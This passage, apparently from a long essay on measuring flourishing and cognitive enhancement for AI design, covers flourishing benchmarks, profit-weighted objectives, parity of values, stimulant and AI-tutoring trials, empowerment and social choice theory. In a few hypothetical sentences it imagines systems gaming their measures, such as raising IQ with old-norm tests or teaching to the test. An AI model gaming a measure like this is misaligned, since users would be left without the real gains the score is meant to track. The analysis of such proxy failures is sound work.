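OpenAI's o3 scored 72 out of 100, the highest of 28 models, and the average was 60. No model reached 90, the target for strong alignment with flourishing, though Hilliard and colleagues admit that this target is somewhat arbitrary. All 28 models are now old, but their scores still show how the index works in practice.

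o3's overall score depended more on which dimensions were included than on which formula combined them. The model scored 43 on faith and between 66 and 88 on everything else. An ordinary average of its seven scores is 73, barely above the geometric mean. Without faith, the geometric mean would be 78. The other six dimensions come from work by the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than a component of it. Gloo, which directed the research, and its collaborators added faith. People who agree with VanderWeele would probably prefer the score without it.

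A geometric mean also magnifies errors in the lowest score. GPT-4o mini got 6 per cent on the multiple-choice questions about character, where guessing among the four options would give about 25. Judges gave its written answers 85 and 82. The multiple-choice result is so far below chance that it may reflect the test's format more than the model's moral judgement, but it pulled the model's character score down to 34, compared with 58 for an ordinary average.

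The formula also doesn't protect against a rare, terrible answer. A harmful reply scores 0, but the benchmark takes an ordinary average of the replies within each dimension. About 44 questions ask for relationship advice. If 43 replies score 85 and one scores 0, the average is still 83.

More fundamentally, the benchmark grades only text. One of its sample questions is "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" Leo could get a perfect answer from his chatbot and keep spending five hours every evening talking to it. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would have to follow people over time to find out whether the advice helps them flourish. They also tested only single replies, while Leo's conversations go on for months.

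### Adding profit to flourishing

Ruan and colleagues want to measure effects on people and their surroundings on six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They combine these in a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1. With equal weights, such a sum would favour a lopsided life like the one the demanding assistant gives Chloe.

Their formulas use the same symbol, ω, for the weights on dimensions and for the weights on people, which are separate choices. With a for people and b for dimensions, the total for two people and two dimensions is

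F = a₁(b₁x₁₁ + b₂x₁₂) + a₂(b₁x₂₁ + b₂x₂₂),

where x₁₂ is the first person's score on the second dimension. The a's settle whether Chloe's gains should count for more than Ana's, perhaps because Chloe is worse off. The b's settle whether friendships count for more than learning. A company could treat all its users equally and still give friendships three times the weight of learning. This version also gives everyone the same b's, although Ana and Chloe may have different priorities.

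Return on Flourishing is the change in F divided by the resources invested, so it can favour small projects. A project that adds 1 point at a cost of 1 has a return of 1. It ranks above a project that adds 50 points at a cost of 100, which has a return of 0.5, even if the company can afford the larger project and has no better use for the money.

For systems that optimise, Ruan and colleagues propose the objective

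R = αΠ + βF,

where Π is profit, engagement, efficiency or output. Here the units matter again. If α and β are both 0.5 and the company records profit in millions of pounds, a profit of £1 million makes up for a one-point fall in flourishing. If it records profit in thousands, £1,000 is enough. They expect β to approach 1 as AI makes goods abundant, so that flourishing becomes the dominant goal, but that follows only if α shrinks as well.

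Ruan and colleagues deny that they are offering a ready-made reward function, and their rules for approving a project are stricter than this equation. Among other things, the result must hold up under alternative weights, and no dimension may fall below an agreed threshold. They imagine a firm where AI raises output by 15 per cent and cuts errors by 12 per cent, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. The project would not automatically pass, and the firm would have to redesign it. A system that only maximised R would accept these losses whenever the gain in profit was large enough.

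### Goods with no exchange rate

All these indices assume that some exchange rate exists between the parts of a life, even if it is hard to find. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) defends the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that sometimes there isn't one. Chang's "small-improvement argument" uses the example of choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet when only taste matters and the chooser has tried both.

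1. The pie tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. Pie with whipped cream tastes better than pie without it.
3. Pie with whipped cream still doesn't taste better than the sorbet.
4. If the pie and the sorbet were equally good, adding cream would have put the pie ahead. It didn't, so they are not equally good.
5. The pie is therefore neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good.

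Chang says the two are "on a par". Single numbers cannot represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. She distinguishes parity from incommensurability, which means only that two things have no common unit. Watching television and falling in love have no common unit, for example, but few people would struggle to say which is better. She also thinks options on a par are comparable, since people can choose between them for reasons.

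Chloe will end up using one assistant or the other, but a single choice doesn't show that she thought the option she took was at least as good, since she may have had to pick something. Her choice therefore doesn't establish how much friendship she would give up for learning, as an economist might argue it does. Similarly, the survey by Benjamin and colleagues gave respondents no way to express indifference, let alone parity. The regression would have produced a weight for every aspect whether or not respondents felt either. To look for parity, researchers could offer the same pair again with a slight improvement to one side and see whether people who had been torn were still torn.

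A more direct objection, to the third step, is that the cream may put the pie slightly ahead by a difference too small for the chooser to detect. Chang answers that people have authority over how things taste to them, so they cannot be ignorant of it in this way. That seems too strong, because people are often unsure which of two dishes they enjoyed more. The argument makes parity plausible but does not prove it.

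Goodman concludes that AI cannot resolve hard choices and that only people can, by committing themselves to an option, but the argument doesn't support a conclusion this strong. Suppose Chloe thinks friendships should make up between 30 and 45 per cent of a weighted average, with health and learning sharing the rest equally, and nothing in her values narrows that range. The demanding assistant then scores between 5.4 and 6.6, and the gentle one scores 6. Raising her health under the demanding assistant from 9 to 9.2 shifts its range to between 5.5 and 6.7, which still doesn't settle which assistant is better for her. This is the same pattern as the pie and the sorbet, and a computer can represent it by keeping the whole range of weights. A single index can't, because its designers have to pick one weight for friendships, and any weight below 37.5 per cent gives Chloe the demanding assistant.

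## Defining and measuring cognitive enhancement

Chloe's index included a score for learning. Psychologists have tested memory and reasoning for more than a century, and it is easy to check whether a student has solved an equation. A designer who gave up on measuring happiness might therefore aim for cognitive enhancement instead, and build a system that helps people think better. But writers disagree about what counts as an enhancement, and a person's test score can rise without any improvement that matters to them.

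### Three definitions

Bostrom and Sandberg's *Cognitive Enhancement* defines cognitive enhancement as amplifying or extending the mind's core capacities by improving "internal or external information processing systems". The internal system is the brain, and the external ones include notebooks and computers. They think computing has so far done more than biology to improve people's ability to process information. On this definition, a change is an enhancement if it increases a capacity beyond the person's previous level.

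A narrower definition excludes medical treatment. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review that compares drugs with exercise, sleep and computer training, uses a version from Dresler and colleagues, in which an enhancement must aim to improve mental functioning beyond what good health requires. Other versions set the threshold at what is normal for human beings. Raising a healthy person's poor memory to the average would be an enhancement under the first version but not under the others.

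The philosophers Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane proposed a "welfarist" definition, which Hirsch (2025) quotes. On their account an enhancement is any state of a person's biology or psychology that raises the chance of a good life in the relevant circumstances. (Sandberg therefore helped to write two of the three definitions.)

To see how they differ, imagine Nadia, a healthy paramedic, takes a drug that gives her an exceptional memory. She learns the dose of every medicine in the ambulance after one reading. She also remembers a fatal crash in complete detail and relives it most nights.

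| Change | More than before | Beyond the normal range | Better chance of a good life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's memory becomes exceptional | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Another drug makes the crash fade from her memory | No | No | Probably |
| A concussed patient regains his old memory | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column depends on circumstances. If Nadia were an interpreter who had never seen anything terrible, the same drug would probably be good for her.

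The welfarist definition also has a political purpose. Azevedo (2016) explains that if treatments are just one kind of enhancement, nothing justifies offering people treatments for disease while denying them other enhancements. He defends the distinction between treatment and enhancement, and thinks one can keep it and still care about well-being. Hirsch observes that the welfarists hoped a shared definition would help resolve the debate, but that theirs does not seem to have done so.

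A designer choosing between these definitions also has to consider how to measure them. She can test whether Nadia has more memory than before, or more than most people. To apply the welfarist definition, she would need a theory of well-being, a way to measure it, and a prediction of how the drug will affect the rest of Nadia's life. Under that definition, cognitive enhancement is no easier to specify than well-being. The other two are easier to compute, but a system that followed them would count Nadia's case as a success even if the drug made her life worse.

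### Why a test score makes a poor target

The best-known measure of cognitive ability is IQ, which locates a person's result among the results of a reference population. Test publishers fit those results to a bell curve, so that

IQ = 100 + 15z,

where z is the number of standard deviations above the average. Someone who does better than 84 per cent of the population has a z of 1 and an IQ of 115.

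IQ is scored relative to a reference population, so if an assistant improved everybody's reasoning by the same amount, the average would still be 100 once the publisher tested a new reference population. Americans' performance on IQ tests rose by roughly three points a decade in the twentieth century, and publishers kept resetting the average. A system that had to raise a person's IQ could therefore do it by giving her a test with old norms. Equal steps in the score may also not be equal gains, as with ratings of life satisfaction. Going from 100 to 115 takes a person past about 34 per cent of the population, while going from 115 to 130 takes her past only about 14 per cent more.

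Practice can raise a test score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. Many reasoning tests use puzzles built from a few rules, and a student who has seen those rules will do better on the next puzzle whether or not she reasons better about anything else. In a 1980 study, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon trained a student to repeat back lists of random digits. Over about twenty months he went from seven digits to 79, largely by treating groups of digits as running times. When they gave him letters instead, he could remember about six.

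*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people learned from an hour of tutoring for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American test for admission to graduate school. The researchers commissioned new questions, in case the AI tutors had seen the old ones in training, and used different questions before and after the tutoring. They also varied which version came first, so that an easier second test could not look like learning. The tutors never saw the final test. A study assistant that trains on its users' test results would need the same precautions permanently, because it could otherwise raise the results by teaching whatever is on the test.

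A real gain in ability may not help people if its benefit is positional, meaning that it depends on being ahead of others. Suppose a thousand applicants compete for a hundred places at a university that admits the highest scorers. An applicant who gains six points from tutoring may overtake a few dozen rivals and get in. If all thousand gain six points, the same hundred get in as before. A system that added up score gains would record 6,000 points of progress, although nobody's chance of a place had changed and every applicant had spent an hour on tutoring. Some of what they learned may be useful regardless of how others score, just as remembering where one left the keys is equally useful if everyone else remembers too. To count only non-positional benefits, designers would have to know what each person will use the ability for.

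### Stimulants in healthy adults

Drugs are a good test of whether enhancement can be treated as a single quantity, because researchers have given the same few stimulants to many people and measured the results. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and modafinil for narcolepsy. Healthy students and office workers take both drugs to work better. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared a single dose with a placebo in adults who were not short of sleep. The effects below are in standard deviations.

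| Drug | Studies | Pooled effect | 95% interval | Clearest gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | Updating items in memory (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibitory control (0.27) |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | None |

In the modafinil studies, 260 participants took both the drug and the placebo, on separate occasions, and 312 took only one. In the methylphenidate studies, 501 took both and fewer took only one.

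An effect of 0.21 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and 0.12 would move them to the 55th. Modafinil's overall effect is below 0.2, the smallest effect that Roberts and colleagues consider meaningful. They also could not get usable data from 22 published papers, many of which reported no effect, so the true averages may be lower. Their conclusion that dextroamphetamine produces no improvement is too strong, because its estimated effect is the same as methylphenidate's and the evidence is only less precise.

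Small gains on laboratory tests might still improve exam results. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, gave 75 students four short texts to study and an exam on them the next day. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. The groups averaged 39.4, 40.9 and 37.8 out of 72 points respectively, differences that could easily be due to chance. With only about 25 students in each group, the result is too imprecise to support the paper's title. For those who took the drug before the exam, the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from about two points worse than placebo to eight points better.

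People who take these drugs may also feel an improvement that tests do not detect. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* reports a trial that found no effect on cognition across a range of doses and many kinds of test, although participants reported greater well-being. A system that relied on asking users whether they were thinking better could mistake such a feeling for cognitive enhancement.

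### More effort, worse choices

The laboratory tests in these studies are mostly simple, such as pressing a key when a signal appears. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) wanted a task closer to the problems people face at work, so in *Not so smart?* they used the knapsack problem. A participant sees ten or twelve items, each with a weight and a value, and has to pick the most valuable set that the knapsack can carry. An obvious method, taking the items with the most value per kilogram first, often fails. If the limit is 10 kg, and the items are one of 6 kg worth £30 and two of 5 kg worth £24 each, this method takes the 6 kg item and leaves no room for the other two, which would have fit together and are worth £48.

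Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 each attended four sessions, at least a week apart. They took a different treatment at each session, in random order and without knowing which: 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. At each session they tried eight knapsack problems twice, with up to four minutes for each attempt.

Participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that, but the average value of the knapsacks fell slightly. Effort rose a good deal, at least with methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. They also moved items in and out of the knapsack about six more times per attempt.

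Bowman and colleagues define quality of effort as the average gain in value per move, and it fell with all three drugs. Part of the drop follows from the definition, because extra moves that achieve nothing lower the average. But there is separate evidence that people chose less carefully, since participants' first full knapsacks had fewer items in common with the best solution after a drug than after a placebo. The drugs seem to have made people more willing to keep trying but less systematic. An AI assistant that measured its success by hours of study or problems attempted would have rated the drugs highly.

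The effects also differed between people, in direction as well as size. Participants whose moves were better than average after a placebo tended to be below average on each of the drugs, and vice versa. The correlation between placebo and drug performance was −0.43 for methylphenidate and −0.55 for modafinil. Random error could weaken a positive correlation but would not normally make it strongly negative. Still, the sample was only forty people, and it is puzzling that those who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, since the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways. The reversal between placebo and drug needs to be replicated in a larger trial before anyone relies on it.

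If people do respond differently to the same drug, average effects are a poor guide for a system that advises individuals. Suppose half of its users gain 0.5 standard deviations from a drug and half lose 0.3. The average effect is +0.1, close to the pooled figure for modafinil, but recommending the drug to everyone would worsen the performance of half the users. The system could try to predict who benefits, but in Bowman and colleagues' study, neither participants' scores on a standard set of cognitive tests nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how the drugs changed their performance on the knapsack task.

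### Performance with a tool, and skill without it

Bostrom and Sandberg's definition of cognitive enhancement includes external tools, so a student who solves more equations with a chatbot is cognitively enhanced for as long as she has it. The definition does not cover how well she solves equations without the chatbot. The company with two study assistants needs to know this, because Design A gives answers and Design B coaches.

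Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two assistants much like these on nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). Both assistants used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. "GPT Base" worked like an ordinary chatbot. "GPT Tutor" had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. Each class was assigned one of the assistants or used only books and notes. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam with no help. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

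The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the marks, here converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | Practice, with any assistant | Exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48 per cent and lowered exam marks by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks and left exam marks roughly unchanged. A company that measured only practice marks would have concluded that working without AI was the worst of the three options, although students learned at least as much that way as with either tool.

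Bastani and colleagues think GPT Base did harm because students used it as a crutch. The message students sent most often was "What is the answer?" GPT Base solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time, but they found that its mistakes explained little of the harm. Students also misjudged what they had learned. Those with GPT Base did not think they had done any worse in the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better.

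One might reply that the exam is artificial, since the students will have chatbots for the rest of their lives. Suppose a student can use GPT Base for a share q of the problems she meets later. If a mark with the tool is worth the same as a mark without it, her average changes by

13.7q − 5.4(1 − q),

which is positive when q is above about 0.28. On this reckoning even GPT Base enhances anyone who has it to hand a third of the time. The calculation is generous, though. It assumes that a few sessions do all the damage they will ever do, and that she needs her own skill only when the tool is missing. With a tool that is often wrong, she also needs it to check the answers. Newer models make fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which weakens this point without removing it, because people now use them for much harder work.

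### Trials that found learning gains

Several more recent trials found that students learned more with AI and kept at least some of the gain without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the rooms allowed AI. Students from those rooms scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the rest on an unaided test immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, and they wrote better essays without help.

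The immediate test had five questions, so 7.2 points is about a third of a question. The effect is modest but in the opposite direction from the Turkish result, which may be because students in this study most commonly used ChatGPT to explain concepts. Students who had it write the essay for them handed in better work on the day, but that advantage had disappeared from the essays they wrote alone a week later. Contractor and Reyes can't be sure that delegation was the cause, since students chose how to use the tool. Only 9 per cent of AI users, probably fewer than ten people, relied on it mainly to do the work.

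Northcutt and colleagues tested newer models on far more people. In summer 2026 they assigned 2,383 participants to an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor, or videos unrelated to the exam. Each half of the exam had 13 AI tutors, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT. People who had AI tutoring improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or between one and a half and two more correct answers out of 27. Their gains were about half a percentage point smaller than those of people with human tutors. The two kinds of tutoring were statistically equivalent for the whole exam and for its mathematics half, but the researchers could not establish equivalence for the verbal half. One of the AI tutors cost less than seven cents a session, while the researchers put the price of a human tutor at $75 an hour.

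This is the best evidence so far that current models can teach, and it has two weaknesses. Participants took the final test immediately after the hour, so nobody knows how much they remembered a week later. The comparison with videos also can't show that a chatbot is better than an hour with a textbook. (The company that ran the study, Handshake, recruited the participants through its own platform.)

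Other trials put more limits on the AI or tested it in ordinary lessons. Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, found that 165 pupils in five British schools did at least as well with an AI tutor as with human tutors, but an expert checked every message before the pupil saw it. *One Click Away* describes a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where pupils used the Khan Academy website with an AI tutor that coached them without giving answers. Their mathematics improved by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as other studies have found for Khan Academy without AI. Most pupils tried the tutor, but used it infrequently and seldom discussed mathematics with it.

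Results are also mixed for adults at work. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who learned a new programming library with AI did substantially worse when later tested without it. In another study, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

Better models alone may not resolve these differences. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the effects of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT, both now old, although GPT-4 is much better at reasoning. But what students asked for and whether the assistant would withhold an answer mattered within every trial that recorded them. A company that wants its assistant to build skill should therefore score it on what users can do alone, some weeks later,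 on questions new to the assistant. These results arrive slowly, and most products collect practice marks and ratings instead.

### Empowerment

All these measures require somebody to decide which skills matter. Some AI researchers try to avoid that decision by measuring how much a person can affect what happens next, whatever they want to happen. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv named this quantity empowerment and defined it as

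E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′).

A is the person's action, S′ is the state of the world some time later, and p(a) is the probability of each action. The mutual information I(A; S′) is the number of bits of information the action gives about the later state. Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S′) over all possible p(a), so it depends on the mixture of actions that would give the person the most influence, not on what she usually does.

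Chloe is in a lift with four buttons, each of which reliably leads to a different floor. If she presses them equally often, knowing which button she pressed removes all uncertainty about which of the four floors she reaches, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With eight such buttons it is 3 bits. Two buttons that lead to the same floor count as one. If the buttons have no effect and the lift stops at random, her empowerment is zero, even though she can still end up on any floor. A two-floor lift that goes to the chosen floor nine times out of ten gives her 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if it always does.

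Chloe's empowerment doesn't fall if she always goes to the same floor. Empowerment resembles the capability approach in that options count even if people never use them. An algorithm can calculate empowerment from a model of the world alone, as it can with Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power.

In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues used a version of this objective to train agents that help a partner in simple simulated worlds, including a cooking game, without guessing what the partner wants. In 2025 Evan Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to a language model that helps people write code. It fills in text that is easy to predict and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make, so she spends her effort on the decisions that determine what the program does. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time, and it made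 38 per cent fewer suggestions. This is encouraging evidence that the assistant is useful, but the sample is small and the study doesn't show whether people who use it become better programmers.

The empowerment formula misses some cognitive enhancements. If someone removes the labels from the lift's buttons, Chloe's empowerment is still 2 bits, because each button still leads to a different floor. Putting the labels back would help her in the way a cognitive aid does, but it would not increase her empowerment. To fix this, designers have to model what Chloe knows and how well she plans, and calculate empowerment from the actions she could deliberately choose instead of those she could physically perform.

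The formula also counts worthless options. A choice among eight shades of grey for a phone's background scores 3 bits, while a choice between having a life-saving operation and refusing it scores 1. A system that maximised bits would have more reason to offer the shades of grey. It would also count new ways for Chloe to injure herself as an improvement, so long as each led to a different outcome. Designers could give more weight to the options that matter, but they would then have to specify which ones do, which empowerment was meant to make unnecessary.

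Increasing one person's empowerment can reduce another's. If Ana and Ben share a flat with one thermostat and four settings, an assistant that works for Ana can secure her 2 bits of empowerment, a free choice among the four settings, by locking Ben out, which leaves him with none. In 2025, Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner found in simulations that assistants trained to empower one person often reduced another's influence and rewards. Training an assistant on both people's empowerment reduced the harm, but the person it was meant to help did less well.

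## Adding up across people

An assistant that serves both Ana and Ben has to weigh her control of the thermostat against his. Any system that serves more than one person needs a social welfare function, a rule that turns many people's well-being or preferences into one ranking of outcomes. Adler and Decancq separate this rule from the measure that supplies each person's number and from the method for handling uncertainty. In the study-assistant example, the measure has already given Ana, Ben and Chloe scores of 9, 7 and 4 under Design A, and 6, 8 and 5 under Design B. The company has been adding these scores but has not yet given a reason for doing so.

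### Rankings that go round in a circle

Suppose the company would rather not compare people's ratings, so it asks users only to rank the options. It has time to build one new feature.

| User | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Quizzes | Summaries | Reminders |
| Ben | Summaries | Reminders | Quizzes |
| Chloe | Reminders | Quizzes | Summaries |

Ana and Chloe prefer quizzes to summaries. Ana and Ben prefer summaries to reminders. But Ben and Chloe prefer reminders to quizzes, so whichever feature the company builds, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Voting in rounds produces a winner but doesn't solve the problem, because whoever sets the order of the votes can make any of the three features win. If the company first puts quizzes against summaries and then the winner against reminders, reminders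 win. If it starts with summaries against reminders, quizzes win.

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions he set, which in plain words are these:

- The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, that option comes higher.
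- Nobody is a dictator, meaning someone whose every preference prevails whatever the others want.
- The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Economists call the last one the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it excludes some popular methods, including the Borda count. In a Borda count with four options, each voter gives four points to the best, three to the next, and so on. If one voter ranks the options W, X, Y, Z and two others rank them X, W, Y, Z, then X beats W by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves X to the bottom of his list, X drops to 9 points and W wins, although he still prefers W to X, as he did before. Borda reportedly replied that he had designed his scheme for honest people when critics pointed out that voters could cheat in this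 way.

The three users' rankings also show why the theorem holds. A group is decisive if the collective ranking must follow its members' preference whenever they agree. The unanimity condition makes all three users together decisive. Suppose Ana and Ben are also decisive as a pair, as they would be under majority voting.

1. Both prefer summaries to reminders, so summaries go above reminders.
2. If quizzes also go above reminders, Ana has got her way on that pair against both of the others.
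3. If quizzes don't go above reminders, they must go below summaries, and then Ben has got his way on quizzes and summaries against both of the others.

So one person overrules everyone else on some pair, and by independence does so whenever opinion on that pair divides in the same way. That person also prevails on other pairs. Suppose Ana prevails on quizzes and reminders, and ranks quizzes first, reminders second and summaries third, while Ben and Chloe both put reminders first. The group ranking puts quizzes above reminders because Ana does, and reminders above summaries because everyone does. It must therefore put quizzes above summaries, whatever Ben and Chloe think about those two. Repeating the argument for the other pairs makes Ana a dictator. If Ana and Ben are not decisive as a pair, similar reasoning makes Chloe a dictator.

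Arrow's result depends on people being free to rank the options in any order. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting avoids cycles when the options lie along a line, each person likes them less the further they are from her favourite, and the number of voters is odd. The middle voter's favourite then wins. The amount of help an assistant gives, from a small hint to a full answer, might fit this pattern. A company could reasonably set that amount by voting, but whole lives differ in too many ways to fit on a line.

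### What more information makes possible

Amartya Sen traced the impossibility to how little information the rule is given. Rankings don't show how strongly anyone feels, but Sen proved in 1970 that replacing them with cardinal utilities, such as the ones Leo's gambles produced, doesn't solve the problem if nobody can compare one person's utilities with another's.

The two study assistants show why. When the rule ranks Design A against Design B, independence lets it use only two numbers per person. Ana's are 9 and 6. If the zero and the unit of her scale are arbitrary, her numbers could just as well be 1 and 0, or 100 and 99, so the company can learn from them only that she prefers A. To tell whether her preference is strong, it would have to compare the gap between her numbers with another gap on her own scale, which requires a third option, or with a gap on someone else's scale. Independence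 rules out the first comparison and the lack of comparability rules out the second, so the company can use only each person's ranking of the two designs.

Equivalent income, calibration questions and other ways of putting people on a common scale are meant to supply the missing comparisons between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains which rules for adding up well-being each kind of comparison allows.

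| What the company can compare | A rule it can then use |
|---|---|
| Levels (is Chloe worse off than Ben?) | Choose the design whose worst-off user is best off |
| Gains and losses (does Ana lose more than Ben gains?) | Add up well-being |
| The zero point (whose life is below neutral?) | Minimise the number of people below zero |
| Levels, gains and the zero point | Add up well-being with extra weight for the worse off |

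Counting people below zero needs very little information and is correspondingly crude, since it ignores how far below zero anyone is.

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed another way around Arrow's theorem: having people grade each option and then ranking the options by their middle grade. The middle rating is 7 for Design A and 6 for Design B, so A would win. This works only if a 7 means the same to everyone. Michael Morreau showed that if people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

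### Five rules, two designs

Even if the three users' ratings are comparable in every way, with 0 as the neutral point, the company still has to choose a rule for combining them.

| Rule | Design A | Design B | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 19 | A |
| Sum of square roots | 7.65 | 7.51 | A |
| Product | 252 | 240 | A |
| Worst-off user | 4 | 5 | B |
| Majority vote | 1 vote | 2 votes | B |

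Utilitarians add up everyone's well-being, so a one-point gain counts the same whoever receives it, even if that person is already the best off.

Prioritarians think instead that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to express this is to add the square roots of the ratings, because a square root grows more slowly as the rating rises. Chloe's move from 4 to 5 then adds 0.24 to the total, and Ben's move from 7 to 8 adds 0.18. Ana's fall subtracts 0.55, more than both gains together, so Design A comes out ahead. A prioritarian who gave even more weight to the badly off could favor Design B. For example, scoring each person at −1/w, where w is the rating, gives Design A a total of −0.504 and Design B a higher total of −0.492.

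The product is usually called the Nash rule, after the mathematician John Nash, who in 1950 used a product of gains to solve bargaining problems. Like the geometric mean, it treats equal proportional changes as equally important and depends on where the scale has its zero. Moving to Design B multiplies Ana's rating by 0.67, Ben's by 1.14 and Chloe's by 1.25, which multiplies the product by 0.95. The company could use this rule without knowing whether Ana's points are the same size as Chloe's, because multiplying all of Ana's ratings by ten would raise both designs' products tenfold.

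Maximin ranks designs by how well the worst-off user does under each. It is a version of John Rawls's difference principle, which Rawls applied to goods such as income and opportunities rather than to well-being. Chloe is the worst-off user under both designs, so maximin favors the one that gives her an extra point. It would do so even if a million other users each lost as much as Ana. The result also depends on the period the numbers cover. Adler and Decancq think the numbers should in principle cover whole lifetimes, and Chloe's low score may reflect one bad year in a very good life.

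In a majority vote everyone has an equal say, however much is at stake for them. Ben and Chloe would outvote Ana even if each gained only a hundredth of a point.

Measurement can matter as much as the choice between these rules. If the neutral point is 2 instead of 0, the product becomes 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 for Design A and 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 for Design B, so the Nash rule now favours Design B. A neutral point of 2 is well within the range that small surveys have found. If the grey circles show Chloe's true scores, 2 and 5, all five rules favour Design B.

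If the company can compare levels and gains but has no meaningful zero, it has fewer rules to choose from. The economists Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that, under a few further conditions, the rule must be either essentially the sum or leximin, which is maximin with ties settled by the next worst-off person. One condition is that people who are indifferent between all the options must not affect the result.

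All these rules depend only on people's numbers, an approach Sen called welfarism and rejected. He showed in 1970 that even the seemingly harmless condition about unanimity can conflict with personal freedom. In his example, Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would next like to read it himself. If each may decide about his own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, yet both would prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd. A system that maximised satisfied preferences would therefore have Prude read a book he doesn't want to read, because he minds Lewd reading it even more.

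### Harsanyi's case for adding

John Harsanyi thought he could prove that the sum is the right rule. His aggregation theorem of 1955 is about gambles as well as certain outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three premises:

1. The overall ranking of gambles from better to worse meets the consistency conditions of expected utility theory.
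2. For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person meets those conditions too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The overall ranking therefore goes by the sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, if one chooses the right unit for each person.

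By premise 3, two gambles are equally good overall if they give everyone the same expected utility, so a gamble's overall value depends only on those expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities in the two outcomes, and by premise 1 the overall value is halfway too. Only a weighted sum always behaves like this. Choosing a suitable unit for each person's utility then makes all the weights equal to 1.

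The Nash rule fails this test. Suppose a coin toss will leave either Ben or Chloe with a utility of 9 and the other with 1, and the alternative is a certain 4 for each. Both prefer the toss, which gives each of them an expected utility of 5. But the product of their utilities is 9 whichever way the coin lands, against 16 for the certain outcome, so a system that maximised the expected product would impose the option they both reject. If the system multiplied their expected utilities instead, the toss would score 25 and the system would choose it, as they prefer. But it would then rate the toss above both of the outcomes it can lead to, which breaks premise 1.

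Some people think this is a reason to doubt the premise, and Peter Diamond argued along these lines in 1967. If a course has one free place and two students have equal claims to it, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing the place to one of them. But Premise 1 implies that the toss is no better, because the result is equally good whoever gets the place.

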